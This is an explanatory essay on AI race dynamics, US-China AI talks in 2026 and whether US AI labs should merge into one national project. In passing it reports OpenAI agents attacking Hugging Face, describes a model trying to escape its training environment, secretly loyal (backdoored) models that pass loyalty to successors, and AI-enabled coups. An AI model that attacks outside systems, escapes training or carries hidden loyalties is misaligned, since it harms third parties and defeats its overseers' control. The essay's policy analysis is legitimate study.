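Nobody can measure C for a real government, so the seven researchers look for signs that people see the danger as growing. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the safety summits of 2023 and 2024 and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. This is good evidence that the public is concerned but weaker evidence that governments are, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence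 until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

### A model in which the size of the disaster makes no difference

Tan considers a later moment, when either of two states could deploy an AGI. It is worth V to the world and is safe with probability π. Deploying it costs the leader I. If it goes wrong, each state loses D. If it works, the follower gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are

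Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. When a state compares leading with following, the two terms cancel, and it prefers to lead whenever

V > I/((1 − 2S)π)

Leading is better than getting nothing, however, only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the range between these thresholds the suicide region. In this range, a state deploys an AGI even though it expects to end up worse off, because it expects to be even worse off if its rival deploys one.

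Suppose the AGI is 80% likely to be safe, deploying it costs 10, each state loses 100 in a disaster, and the follower gets none of the prize. A state then prefers leading to following once the AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deploying it has a positive expected payoff only above 37.5. If each state would lose 1,000 in a disaster instead, the second threshold rises to 262.5 and the first stays at 12.5. A worse disaster therefore widens the suicide region between the two thresholds, but doesn't raise the value at which states start to prefer leading.

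In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence works differently only because a state that refrains from a first strike can expect peace to continue. Waiting therefore protects it from the disaster. With the same numbers, the prize would have to exceed 37.5 before an attack made sense, and this threshold would be higher for a more destructive war.

The cancellation also requires both AGIs to be equally safe. If a state thinks its own is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, going first is worth an extra 10 to it because it could prevent a disaster from the rival's AGI. Tan calls this extra value the saviour premium. It covers the entire cost of deployment, so the state would go ahead even if its AGI had no other value. The more such a state fears a catastrophe, the sooner it deploys. The formula also has a more hopeful implication, which Tan does not stress, that a state that thinks its own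 AGI is the less safe one waits longer as the disaster gets worse. But governments probably find it easier to believe that the other side is reckless.

### Why the answers differ

Tan compares leading with following, but leaves out the case in which neither state deploys. Suppose the AGI in the numerical example is worth 20, which lies in the suicide region. A state expects −14 if it leads, −20 if it follows and 0 if neither deploys. It would therefore prefer not to deploy if it could trust its rival not to deploy either. On Tan's figures, the two states are in a trust dilemma, much like states in the middle range of Roussel and colleagues' model.

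Tan leaves this case out because in Tan's model the race is already under way and each state assumes its rival will accelerate, whereas in RAND's model states decide whether to start racing. Mutual restraint could also break down as AGI became more valuable. Once AGI was worth more than 37.5, a state would gain by deploying it even if its rival never did, and each might try to deploy it just before the other.

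The two models therefore suit different situations. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states can still affect the risk by choosing how carefully to work, while in Tan's they are certain their rival will deploy an equally dangerous system at any moment. The leading powers look closer to the first situation, since neither has an AGI ready to deploy and their developers still decide how much safety work to do. Tan's result is more useful as a warning about what could happen near the end of the race.

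Some of Tan's remedies would change how the prize is divided. If the follower in the example were guaranteed 40% of it, neither state would have a reason to deploy until deployment was best for the two combined. If a disaster cost 1,000, the guaranteed share would have to be 49%. The winner might refuse to share it, as with the windfall pledge that Bova and colleagues studied. Tan also suggests requiring a developer to put down a deposit, which it would lose if it deployed an AGI without an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region, the deposit would have to be twice what the disaster would cost one state, and Tan admits that nobody could afford this for a global catastrophe. There is also no authority that could collect the deposit from a superpower.

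Inspection looks more practical. If a leader could confirm that its rival was far from AGI, it could stop worrying about being second and take its time. But if the follower learned that the leader was about to succeed, it might rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat. Despite their different assumptions, both models suggest that a desperate follower could be the one to break a pause.

### Rivals that were weaker than they seemed

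In a trust dilemma, a state's beliefs about its rival can decide whether it races, and these beliefs may be badly wrong. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the American programme. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that such weapons might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized. By 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and German research stayed small while the Manhattan Project grew to employ more than 100,000 workers.

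In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found documents in Strasbourg that showed how far behind the Germans were in developing an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project soon afterwards because he no longer had a reason to work on the bomb. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The project had another purpose by then because the United States was still at war with Japan, but the news about Germany had still come too late to stop it.

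The "missile gap", the Cold War scare that Emery-Xu and colleagues use as an example, followed a similar course. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental missiles. Satellite photographs had largely disproved this by autumn 1961, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967.

Governments can also underestimate a rival. The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, came years earlier than most American analysts expected. Still, the two overestimates suggest that a government programme acquires other purposes and supporters as it grows, and may continue after its leaders learn that the rival was weak. If so, inspections would help most before a state commits to a huge project.

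### The call to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare for an internationally coordinated slowdown of automated AI research, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP recommends that Washington use its talks with China to work out how to check that each side complies.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and could outrun people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and warned that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

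Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with access like that of employees, to check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but the other two depend on rivals and governments. Amodei thought even one or two extra years of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

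Neither government welcomed the proposal. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, as *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports. The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI. US House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China.

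Chinese state media questioned the motive for slowing down. Amodei had written that pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, and *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cited Chinese experts who saw slowing down and racing ahead as two ways of containing China. Such suspicion makes sense in Roussel and colleagues' model, because a joint pause leaves a follower that is 0.2 behind with a 12% chance of winning, and if the winner takes everything, the follower gets nothing when it loses. A pause would appeal more to Beijing if it came with a share of the benefits.

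State media accepted that the danger is shared. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, argued that even the winner of a race could not escape the risks, and concluded that the US and China should cooperate. Tan starts from almost the same premise but predicts that they will race.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments were already talking about AI, having held their first dialogue on it during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that when Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. The White House's name for the talks includes "super intelligence", but it uses this term, which Trump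 prefers, for AI in general, so the name does not necessarily limit the talks to systems far beyond human ability.

Trump agreed to talks but said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the US lead over China at a year or more and did not want to open up American AI to a country that was behind.

The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents from one country broke into sensitive systems in the other, neither government would have an obvious way to show that it had not ordered an attack. This example comes from the researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the channel's value would depend on what counted as an incident and who answered at each end.

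Before the US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. On 16 November, three days before the talks, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips.

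The Shenzhen meeting produced general promises. Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

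Trump told reporters that he and Xi both thought at least minimal safeguards would be good. When asked what these would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Back in Washington the next day, he said the two countries could set up safeguards together, but added, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

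The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). In December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, said the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen.

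These events fit both models. Tan expects states to race however much they fear a disaster, while Roussel and colleagues expect them to race if they fear it too little. Trump called AI "almost completely good" in Shenzhen, which suggests he thinks losing control of it would do fairly little harm. A better test would be whether a government that took the danger very seriously still raced.

### A partial pause by American companies

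OpenAI and Anthropic say they take the danger seriously and have slowed down. Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and asked about a quarter of its product engineers to focus on safety. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model until at least January and moved more than 100 employees to safety-related work. Sam Altman said the slowdown had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage.

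Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, would not slow the race because the winner would still take everything. The companies slowed down in response to the Hugging Face attack, which is some evidence against this, but they did so only partly and the US government did not join them. The companies also have less to lose by coming second than a state does in Tan's model, where the loser gives up its independence.

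Senior Chinese AI figures declined to follow. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said, "Development is paramount." Free Press Journal reports that he would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei wants a legal speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, so their positions overlap more than the headlines suggest. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted compulsory reporting of accidents and urged both countries to agree on what counts as an accident.

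This resembles the scenario in which the leader pauses and the follower races, except that companies are pausing instead of a state. Their government has not paused, and both American and Chinese competitors can use the time to catch up. According to Xataka, Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months. If every American developer stopped completely and Chinese developers kept their pace, the lead would be gone within that time.

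## Would one national project be safer, faster and better guarded than several companies?

Merging the leading American AI developers into a single national project would probably make their models harder to steal, but the government could provide much of the same protection without a merger. A merger could speed development up or slow it down, and its effect on the race with China is also uncertain. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, is the fullest comparison of one project with several, and it finds the overall effect "very unclear". Forethought tentatively guesses that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

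### The proposals

The best-known case for a single national project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the 2024 *Situational Awareness* essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of AGI project, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site. He expected AI companies to join more or less voluntarily, probably in a joint venture under defence contracts, so their staff would not have to become government employees.

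Aschenbrenner argued that start-ups could not keep out Chinese spies or be trusted with what would amount to a weapon. He also wanted the West to pool its efforts, win the race and then keep superintelligence away from Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups. But he was mainly predicting that a national project would happen, and he was not confident that a government would run it competently.

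That November, Congress's advisers on China took up the idea. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report as calling the two countries "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. The proposal would let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and would give their supplies priority over other orders. It does not require the companies to merge, so they could go on competing with one another.

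To examine how such a project might work, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They concluded that the project would need a new, heavily guarded data centre and a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons. However, most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that the government could run the project day to day. Harris and Harris therefore favour a partnership in which companies do the research and officials supervise security, safety and the chain of command.

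In 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica* compares this with Roosevelt's decision to give the atomic bomb to the military, but the force coordinates policy and the companies remain separate. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the state to take the companies over, arguing that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction.

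### Speed

A merger would let one team use computing power that is now split between several companies. If three equal companies merged, and each one's computing power would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, the tripled supply would bring a given training run forward by about nine and a half months.

This would be a one-off gain. If the merged project then advanced 20% more slowly than the companies would have, it would lose the gain after about four years, or after 19 months if it advanced at half their speed. These figures are only illustrative, and the real gain would probably be smaller, because the companies need much of their computing power to serve customers and progress also depends on better methods.

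Forethought expects a single project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive. Aschenbrenner recounts that the Manhattan Project started slowly. After Einstein's warning in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. His colleague Leo Szilard thought officials had delayed the work by at least a year. In 1941 an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months. The full-scale effort began only that December, but the project tested its first bomb less than four years later.

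That success is only a partial guide to AI. The US government started the atomic project and directed it throughout. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* says AI has developed in the opposite way. A government that merged today's companies would interrupt work already under way and would have to combine teams that use different software, chips and methods.

A merged project might also rely too heavily on one approach. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, say that private investment already heavily favours the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They want public money for alternatives in case China finds a better design. A single project could fund several approaches if its managers chose to, as the Manhattan Project did. It developed several ways of enriching uranium alongside the production of plutonium, and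 when its first design for a plutonium bomb proved unworkable in 1944, another was already in development.

The need for public money is a weaker reason for a state project than it was in the 1940s. Chessen and Martell put the annual cost of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon programme at about 0.4% of American output each, equivalent to $100 billion today. Harris and Harris cite a forecast that the biggest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI, which is almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary spending. They suggest that a state project could keep private investors by paying them from the sale of any models that are safe to release.

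Better security would take time. Harris and Harris know of several teams that have studied whether existing data centres could be upgraded to withstand the most capable state attackers, and the teams' preliminary answer is no. A secure project would therefore have to wait for a new building and for equipment that is often on back order. The Washington Examiner opinion column *The government has no business in AI* warns that politicians might add requirements for union labour or American-made equipment, which would raise the cost and lengthen the delay.

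Pooling would therefore help most in a short push near the end of a race, because bureaucracy would have little time to build up. But Aschenbrenner wants the government to start a couple of years early, so that it can improve security and build a working organisation first. Starting that early would give bureaucracy more time to build up, and the project could lose its advantage in speed.

### Racing

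A single project would end the race between American companies. In theory, fewer competitors take fewer risks, unless those that remain are more hostile to each other. Forethought expects some benefit but thinks it may be modest, because teams could still compete inside the project and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because rivals examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible and try to sell safer products, at least when customers can tell the difference.

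The main hope regarding foreign rivals is that pooling companies' efforts in one project would lengthen the United States' lead. Going faster now could then let it slow down later, during the dangerous stage between human-level AI and superintelligence, when caution matters most.

This works only if China does not do the same. If China also merged three equal companies, then on the assumptions above each country would gain nine and a half months. The American lead would not change, and safety researchers would have nine and a half months less to do their work. Forethought thinks China might even be better at centralising than the United States.

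China would almost certainly notice an American project. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that its electricity use would be impossible to hide. Harris and Harris expect China to respond by speeding up and trying to disrupt the project, but they think a project would change little because China is already pushing hard. Their main evidence is a Chinese plan, announced in early 2025, to invest one trillion yuan in AI infrastructure. They value this at $275 billion, based on what it buys inside China. At the usual exchange rate it is $137 billion, which is a better measure for imported equipment.

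Beijing may have more left to add than that, since it has neither merged its leading developers nor taken over their research. An American national project would give it a strong reason to do both. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to the 2024 essays, similarly argues that describing AI as a matter of national survival helps to create the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner claims only to predict.

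Chessen and Martell add that the United States might lose an all-out race. Training larger models takes huge amounts of electricity and construction, and China excels at providing both. It planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding five times as much power generation each year as the United States. American controls on chip exports put China at a disadvantage, though Chessen and Martell think it can partly make up for them with larger numbers of older chips.

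Even a longer lead would help only if the project used it to slow down. Forethought suspects that slowing down would be politically harder for a project set up to beat China than for separate companies. The Manhattan Project did not stop when its leaders learned how far behind Germany was. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on false estimates of German and Soviet progress. The project also accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere.

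### Security

When several companies develop advanced AI, a thief needs to get through the defences of only one. A single project would have fewer systems to protect, more money for security and closer help from intelligence agencies. The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone who copies them has the whole model.

Harris and Harris describe the companies' security as poor. Insiders told them that foreign states regularly stole the weights of leading models, and a researcher described a running joke that their own company was "the leading Chinese AI lab". These accounts are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check them. But a former Google engineer did pass AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and a RAND study cited by Hastings-Woodhouse found that companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help.

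Forethought points out that a single project would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than they did.

A merger would also leave many weaknesses in place. A former special forces operator told Harris and Harris that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key part of a $2 billion data centre. The centre's head of security said getting it running again would take at least six months. Simple additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack, though most of the details are redacted. Harris and Harris found that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the small chips that monitor servers even when the main machine is off. Separate companies at separate sites at least provide a reserve if one site fails. A single project could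 spread its computers over several sites, but intelligence specialists thought the links between them would be too vulnerable.

The Manhattan Project shows that even a closely guarded state project can leak. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, tried to tell people only what their work required, and the army censored the mail at Los Alamos. Yet Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom British security had cleared, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, whom the project hired at 18, also passed on secrets about the bomb. Stalin knew of the project well before Harry Truman, who learned about it in full only after becoming president in April 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

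Stealing AI could save a rival more time than that. Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and make plutonium, but a thief with a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it. The few hundred researchers on an AI project would be easier to watch than the Manhattan Project's huge workforce, but a smaller workforce would not have stopped Fuchs, who needed the secrets to do his job.

A more recent leak is a closer parallel to AI because it involved software. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA, an agency that would probably help guard a national AI project. A month later, attackers used one of the tools to lock computers in about 150 countries, including computers in British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

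Forethought thinks merging the companies' projects into one would do more to stop less capable attackers from stealing model weights than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-guarded project and the strongest motive to try. If so, a merger would help more against a rogue programme than against the main rival. That partly supports Aschenbrenner's fear that private companies would let superintelligence spread to dozens of rogue states.

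But the government could protect AI companies without merging them. It could guard several companies, or set strict security standards and make the companies pay to meet them. Forethought sees no reason in principle why this would fail, though it admits it lacks security expertise. Harris and Harris want the government to secure the existing companies whether or not it starts a national project. The security case for merging therefore depends on whether the government has enough skilled people and secure equipment to protect several developers at once.

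### Safety rules for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but asks what would make a centralised American project less dangerous. The project should find out how hard it is to control AI that is smarter than people, stay willing to give up the race if it cannot race safely, and plan for what happens after AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features to support these priorities. The last column of the table gives an assessment of whether each needs a national project.

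| Feature | What it involves | Does it need a national project? |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports, an emergency channel and protection for dissenters | No, a law could require it of companies |
| Pause protocols | Staff can halt training, and each new stage needs evidence of safety | No, a law could require it of companies |
| Board oversight | Independent experts approve larger models and their use in research | No, a regulator could do this for every company |
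| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the precautions and another estimates the danger | No, a law could require it of companies |
| Geopolitics division | Officials track rivals and plan for crises such as theft or threats of war | No, but it is government work |
| Verification project | Researchers develop ways to check compliance with a treaty | No, but it needs public money |
| Automated research plan | Limits on the authority and speed of AI that does AI research | No, a law could require it of companies |

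The emergency pause would work like the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. A technician who saw a model trying to break out of its training environment would tell a designated colleague, who would halt the training. This colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the technician would explain the decision to the audit and risk teams. If they found the danger credible, the case would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours.

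Before training could resume, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe. They would also need one before training a model, after the first main phase of training, before using the model inside the project and before giving it access to more systems. Each step would require approval from more than a simple majority of the board.

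The teams would report every three months, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

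The project would also limit how much AI could speed up its research. If AI made the work 30 times as fast, people might need 30 times as many hours to check it.

Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's. A project that followed these rules would therefore probably have to pause, which conflicts with the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's aim of racing to AGI.

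A national project would have one clear advantage, since it could set a single threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful American competitor would overtake it. Anthropic's policy, for example, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was pulling ahead. But a law covering every American developer would solve the same problem, and neither the law nor a national project would bind China.

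State ownership could even weaken oversight. The United States has a stronger safety regulator for private nuclear reactors than for state weapons plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets binding rules for civilian reactors, most of which belong to power companies. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the government's nuclear weapons sites. The Department of Energy must give it access and respond to its recommendations, but does not have to accept them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the AI project's board binding powers, which would avoid this weakness if the government respected them.

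### Accidents behind closed doors

State secrecy can also hide accidents that others need to learn from. In April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, so it had a strong reason to hide the cause. It blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated medical records.

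The official story lasted 13 years. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's regional chief at the time of the accident, admitted that the military was responsible. Two years later, a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

The case is a better guide to how a rogue programme might behave than to how an American one would, because the Soviet Union had no free press or independent courts. But democracies have also kept dangerous releases secret. In December 1949 the US government's plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, deliberately released radioactive iodine in an experiment, and the public did not learn of it until 1986.

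An AI accident in a sealed government facility might be even easier to hide, because it might not make anyone ill. OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, which had its own reasons to investigate. Private companies also have reasons to keep quiet about their failures, but they cannot classify the evidence as a state secret. A national project would need inspectors with security clearance who did not answer to its managers.

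### Objections to a state project

In June 2026, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, objected to all government ownership of AI, from full nationalisation to small equity stakes. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, and that some of today's leading AI firms were unknown to the public a few years ago. Under state control, he argues, officials would choose the winners and companies would compete for political favour. He thinks this would weaken the United States against China and give the government influence over what AI tells people.

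Thierer's best recent example is a money-losing steel plant in Illinois, which the Trump administration kept open by using its special stake in U.S. Steel. He also cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who led the board that regulated American airlines in the 1970s. Kahn found the board so protective of existing airlines that he helped to abolish it. Another example, from an opinion piece summarised by OODA Loop, is the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the Manhattan Project's plants in 1946 and put nuclear weapons before cheap electricity.

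These examples show that governments often protect favoured firms and pursue political goals. They are weaker evidence about how fast governments can reach a clear technical target, since the government that regulated airlines badly also built the atomic bomb and reached the Moon. Chessen and Martell would reply that AGI is not that kind of target, because its value lies in thousands of different uses. Thierer's point about innovation also depends on the assumption that faster progress is better. Someone who fears losing control of AI might welcome a slow bureaucracy, as long as it was not trying to win a race.

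War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) notes that unelected AI executives take decisions that could harm millions of people, and concludes that every developer needs outside oversight because goodwill is not enough. This argument supports regulation but does not require state ownership. Thierer also prefers generally applicable rules to ownership, but he dislikes licensing and lengthy reviews, on which most of Hastings-Woodhouse's safety features depend.

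Chessen and Martell oppose a secret military programme because they think it would destroy trust in AI. They compare AI with nuclear power, which has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public support partly because people associated it with weapons. They would prefer a large programme that is public and civilian, as Apollo was. It would pay for research, education, energy and safety, and leave many organisations to develop and use AI.

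A programme that shares its knowledge widely also makes that knowledge easier for rivals to acquire. Chessen and Martell accept that the most expensive models will need protection from theft, so parts of their programme would still be secret. But Apollo suggests that a public programme can stop for safety during a race. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a launch pad test. NASA sent up no crews for the next 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft, and it still beat the Soviet Union in the race to land people on the Moon.

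### Between one project and many

Aschenbrenner considers a government project inevitable, but Forethought disagrees. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support at least two developers. Competition law also discourages monopolies, and governments usually get military technology by contracting with companies.

Forethought thinks that having a good version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. It suggests that a central project could do only safety testing and the first phase of training, then share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. This would pool computing power while preserving some competition, but each company that received a model's weights would be another place they could be stolen from.

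Alternatively, the companies could stay separate but need approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. This would preserve different approaches to research and bring many of the safety benefits of a single project, without giving Beijing such a clear signal to start its own. However, it would not pool computing power, and the government would have more sites to protect.

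The second design looks better unless the government can protect a single developer but not several, or China has too few chips to keep up, so an American merger would lengthen the lead instead of speeding up both sides. Forethought gives both possibilities as reasons it might be wrong to oppose a merger.

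## Would state control put too much power in too few hands?

Forethought leans against a merger mainly because a single national project would hold more power than any AI company has now. The need for soldiers and officials to cooperate has also held back many rulers, and AI could weaken that check. But company executives are unelected, so leaving AI to them also has dangers.

### How a merger would concentrate power

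A merger removes the project's domestic rivals and gives it their computers and staff. The project then no longer faces other organisations with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. Competing developers also have a much stronger commercial reason than a monopoly to convince customers that their models serve the customer and not the developer.

Outsiders would then lose access to the best systems. A company that keeps a powerful model to itself loses sales to rivals, so competition pushes companies to sell good models quickly and cheaply. A national project could use its best models internally and release weaker ones, or none. Newspapers, courts and opposition parties would then have to scrutinise the project with worse models than it uses itself.

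The president could also supervise one project much more closely than five, although Forethought expects AI developers to work with the US government in either case. The project would gain some of the state's other resources, and the executive would no longer depend on suppliers that could refuse its terms, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's.

A secret loyalty would be harder to discover with fewer independent experts. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has trained it to advance that person's interests while it appears to serve its official users. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a sophisticated version that needs no trigger and pursues the attacker's goals in many situations. If such a model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Experts at one company can look for signs of a secret loyalty in another company's models, but a single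 project would rely mostly on its own staff, one of whom might have planted it.

Forethought thinks a merger would give fewer people a say in what kind of future AI brings, and might let a small group seize permanent control. It finds the benefits for safety, speed and security too doubtful to outweigh these drawbacks.

That judgement depends on how likely the other disasters are. Forethought's researchers put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI below 10%, and note that many others put it higher. Suppose a merger raised the chance of permanent dictatorship by two percentage points, and that dictatorship and loss of control were equally bad. If the chance of losing control were 10%, the merger would have to cut it by a fifth to be worthwhile. If the chance were 50%, a cut of one twenty-fifth would be enough. Someone very worried about losing control could therefore accept Forethought's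 account of power and still favour a merger that made AI only slightly safer.

### Coups that need few people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, because the group would no longer need many people's help. Its leader might be a head of state, a military commander or the head of an AI project. They worry about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, whether secretly or openly, and about a few people having exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

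A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems and openly require the systems to follow presidential orders. A human officer ordered to arrest members of parliament may delay, resign or question whether the order is legal, but an AI system trained only to obey would carry it out.

South Korea shows how much the reluctance of soldiers and police to carry out orders can matter in a democracy. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the members out. The soldiers did not, and less than three hours after the declaration 190 members voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said parliament had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers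 and police were half-hearted in carrying out their orders.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly try to join the side they expect to win, to avoid fighting one another. Plotters must therefore persuade the rest of the army that they have already succeeded, but they would not need to persuade a force of machines that was loyal to them.

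Refusing an order does not always stop a government. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The army replaced him, and his troops entered the city with other units the next month. AI would remove this check, which sometimes fails but has no obvious substitute.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei makes the same point about everyday repression. Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to what most people will do. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

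Armies of that kind do not exist yet, but AI surveillance is much closer. East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 full-time staff and roughly twice as many informers to watch 16 million people. Amodei points out that recording every conversation in public places might be constitutional even in the United States. Nobody could sort through so many recordings before, but AI could transcribe them all and estimate each citizen's loyalty.

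### The case for public ownership

Ackerman, who wants the state to take over the AI companies, objects that most people cannot see what happens inside the laboratories. He also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. He says it would have regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He sees this as a company proposing how much harm the public should accept.

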